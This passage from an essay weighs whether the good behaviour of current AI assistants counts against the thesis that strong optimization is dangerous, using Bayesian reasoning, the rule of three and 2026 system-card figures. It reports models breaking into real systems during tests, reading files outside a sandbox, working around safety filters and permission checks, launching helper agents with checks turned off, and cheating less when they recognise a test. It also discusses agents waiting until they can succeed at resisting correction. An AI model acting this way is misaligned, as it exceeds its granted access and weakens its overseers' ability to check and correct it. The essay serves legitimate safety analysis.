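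*Weak optimization.* *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that people worry about one class of systems but experiment on another, and that calling both "AI" hides the difference. Nobody would study the hand-written opponents in a 2000s shooting game to learn how language models work. Grace imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees. At one end is a thermostat, and toward the other is a machine that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to control the temperature better. If assistants are near the thermostat end, their good behaviour is almost no evidence against the thesis. But a defender of the thesis who dismisses their good behaviour because they are too weak must also dismiss their blackmail and cheating as evidence for it.

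Short tasks may have kept assistants harmless, and this explanation may become easier to check as developers train agents on longer tasks. Todd, a writer on AI risk, argues that training systems to pursue broad, long-term goals brings problems that weren't serious with chatbots. Such a system is likely to learn self-preservation even if its goal is good, such as making scientific discoveries. If the explanation is right, agents should protect themselves more often as their training tasks get longer.

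If assistants are safe because they were given a good target, the thesis is wrong. A defender could answer that the developers found one of the rare targets that are safe to optimize strongly, but that target clearly wasn't perfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that the model then did something similar in environments outside that training. If a strong optimizer can be safe with a target this rough, safe targets aren't rare.

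*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives are a problem in a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals. But it says developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error, partly because such systems don't optimize distant outcomes very hard. If the resulting systems are safe because they are weak optimizers, the proposal could succeed without contradicting the claim that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target.

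The assistants may be optimizing, but below the threshold at which optimization becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) allows for something like this. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, but lists sudden changes in capabilities and inclinations with scale as a limitation of that argument.

Capable assistants may behave well because they have no opportunity to gain from behaving badly. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly don't do very objectionable things, because doing so isn't in their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Whatever keeps it safe after that change has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues answer that the change won't be so sharp.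 Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't conquer the world. They say AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

That is a good answer to anyone who assumes a sudden jump, but it is weaker against an agent that understands its situation, because such an agent has a reason to wait through the middle stage too. For patience to explain the good behaviour, though, every copy of every model would have to be patient and judge its chances correctly. If many agents had real chances to gain something by resisting and none tried, that explanation would become less believable.

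### What the absence has to cost

Anyone who thinks that misbehaviour supports the thesis has to let its absence count against the thesis. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If T is the thesis and E is some possible finding, then

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E).

P(T) is the probability of the thesis before anyone checks for E, and P(T | E) is its probability once E has been observed. By the formula, P(T) is the average of the probabilities the thesis could have after the check, weighted by how likely each of them is.

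The two changes need not be the same size. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance. They think people would by now have a 10% chance of catching an assistant in a serious attempt to gain power if the thesis is true, and a 2% chance if it is false. Catching one would raise the probability of the thesis to 83%, while not catching one would lower it only to 48%. This person can consistently treat one bad case as strong evidence and years of good behaviour as weak evidence, because they expected bad cases to be rare either way.

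A bolder believer might have put the chance of a bad case at 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A bad case would then raise the claim's probability from 50% to 75%, while its absence would lower it to 12.5%. Barnett and colleagues' argument is strong against this believer, though weak against the cautious one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their list of bad cases looks just like what their theory predicts. The more confidently the theory predicts such cases, the more its probability should fall if they become rare.

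In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. By the same logic, an equally thorough search that found no break-ins should have made the company a little more confident.

The number of friendly conversations matters much less than it seems to. If an assistant would answer a question about soup politely whether or not the thesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying a billion such ratios still gives 1. A few situations in which a dangerous optimizer would probably act differently from a safe one provide more evidence than all of those conversations.

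### Dangers that nobody notices

People can also fail to notice harm or preparations for it. The threshold calculation, which lowered the thesis's probability from 50% to 37.5% after four of ten orders of magnitude were found safe, assumed that tests would reveal any danger present.

Suppose instead that the tests detect an existing danger only half the time. If the thesis is true, there is a 60% chance that the threshold lies beyond the four tested orders, leaving no danger to detect, and a 40% chance that it lies within them, in which case the tests miss the danger half the time. The chance of a clean record is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If the thesis is false, a clean record is certain. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, and the probability of the thesis falls to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

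| Chance of noticing an existing danger | Probability of the thesis after four safe orders |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 44.4% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 0% | 50.0% |

If current methods are poor at detecting danger, the good behaviour of capable assistants is weaker evidence against the thesis, but it still isn't evidence for it. Someone who thinks detection is poor should also expect better methods to find dangers that the old ones missed. If better methods don't find any, poor detection becomes a less plausible explanation for the good behaviour.

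Stronger models may be better at hiding what they do. Suppose the tests detect every danger in the first three orders of magnitude and none in the fourth. Four clean results then lower the probability of the thesis to 41%, the same as three would. Evidence from models too weak to hide anything keeps its full value, even if the newest models hide their behaviour successfully.

Nobody knows how likely misbehaviour is to be noticed, but there are reasons to doubt that the chance is near 100%. According to the system card, outside evaluators caught the recent break-ins and a milder case in which the model read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). Anthropic's internal evaluations caught neither. The company says its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and situations with several agents, the settings that matter most here. It also found that Mythos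 5.1 was better than earlier released models, on some tests, at completing a hidden side task without detection.

### What a clean sample can't exclude

Even if testers detect every disaster, they can't rule out rare ones. If n independent trials produce no disasters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no disasters, (1 − 0.003)^1,000, is about 5%.

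A thousand trials without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 0.3% per task. But if a billion people each gave an assistant one task a day, that rate would cause three million disasters a day, and a lack of news reports about them would rule it out.

Much larger samples exist. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources, after an early search missed some in which a model had internet access. The wider search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. For anything worse than those four, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 160 million, or roughly six cases a day at a billion tasks a day.

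That limit is too low if most of the transcripts gave the model no way to do serious damage. If we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access, the limit rises to about one in three million, or around 330 cases a day. If Claude would have missed half of the serious cases, this higher limit doubles.

Less serious misbehaviour does occur in real work. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, which could still mean up to 100,000 cases in a billion. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since extra access was useful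 to the model, but it also counts against the idea that current models are secretly gathering power to keep.

A more basic limitation of the rule of three is that it assumes each task carries an independent chance of disaster. That isn't true of an agent that attacks only when it expects to succeed. Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with captive dragons, which roast their captors once they are fully grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can learn much from dragons, since they don't exist. Even so, if an agent waits until it can succeed, no amount of good behaviour while it is weak would put a limit on the risk once it is strong. Only a theory of what changes as agents become more capable could do that, or a test in which a weak agent had a real chance of succeeding.

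### When the model knows it is a test

Developers' reports from 2026 show that evaluation awareness is common and probably growing. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model's internal activity revealed awareness of being tested that the model didn't put into words, as in earlier models. The *Risk Report* lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

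*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from the system card for the next version. An investigator with interpretability tools looked at each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

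These figures don't show how much worse the model would have behaved otherwise, and cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real systems.

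An experiment on one task suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a user of the forum LessWrong, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the added line was much more obvious than the hints a model would normally find. But a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without that line by a factor of nearly five.

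As a rough guide, suppose that 1,000 audits found nothing dangerous and that the 43% in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice provide no evidence. That leaves 570 useful audits. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour then rises from 0.3% to 0.53%, which is a fairly small loss of evidence. The loss would be much larger if the model mainly recognised the scenarios that offered it real power, since those may well be the least realistic ones. The remaining 570 might then contain hardly any situation in which a dangerous model would have acted.

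A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from ordinary use less than the evidence from laboratory tests. Most people who ask an assistant for help aren't testing it, and a model that can't tell tests from real work has to behave well in both to pass the tests. Evidence from ordinary use is weak mainly because tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet give the assistant little power to seize. Laboratory tests can offer more power but are easier to recognise. The most informative cases would be real work that gave the assistant a real chance to seize power, but developers have good reasons not to arrange many of those.

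In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 remains low. This judgement is reasonable, but it covers only one model in its present uses, not strong optimization in general.

### What would count heavily against the thesis

The strongest evidence against the claim would be an agent that optimizes hard for a long time, has a real chance to gain power, pursues an imperfect target and still harms nobody. If any of the first three conditions were missing, the good behaviour could be explained by weak or brief optimization, a lack of opportunity or a perfect target.

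Suppose the school's agent spends two years raising test scores. Before anyone checks for harm, researchers measure its strength, excluding any gains from cheating. Each term, despite broken servers and syllabus changes, it achieves results that had a one-in-a-million chance by default, which is about 20 bits of optimization. It can also reach the examination board's computers, and controlling them would raise the scores further. The researchers confirm that this opportunity is real by telling a second copy of the agent to take control of a sealed replica of those computers, which it usually does. The original agent sees no signs of a test, and the researchers find no sign in its internal activity that suspicion affects its choices. After two years, it has never touched the board's computers, kept spare resources for itself or resisted correction.

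Suppose a defender had claimed that optimization above 15 bits is dangerous for virtually any target and had given this result a 5% chance, while a critic had given it 80%. The likelihood ratio is 1/16, so someone who started at even odds should now give the defender's claim a probability of about 6%. The defender could still say that test scores are an exception, so the researchers should repeat the study with the heating bill, the buses and other targets chosen beforehand. The limit version would lose much less probability, since the danger might begin at 200 bits.

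Such a study is risky because it gives a possibly dangerous agent a real opportunity to do harm. Researchers could limit the harm by letting the agent reach something that is valuable to its goal but that people could easily do without, such as a rack of spare servers. The result would then be evidence about harm of that size, and only indirectly about extinction.

Today's assistants meet some of these conditions. Their targets are certainly imperfect, and the assistants are very capable. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Nobody has shown that an assistant steers strongly toward one outcome for months while it has a realistic way to gain power. A 30-hour proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is impressive, but gaining power wouldn't have made the proof any more correct.
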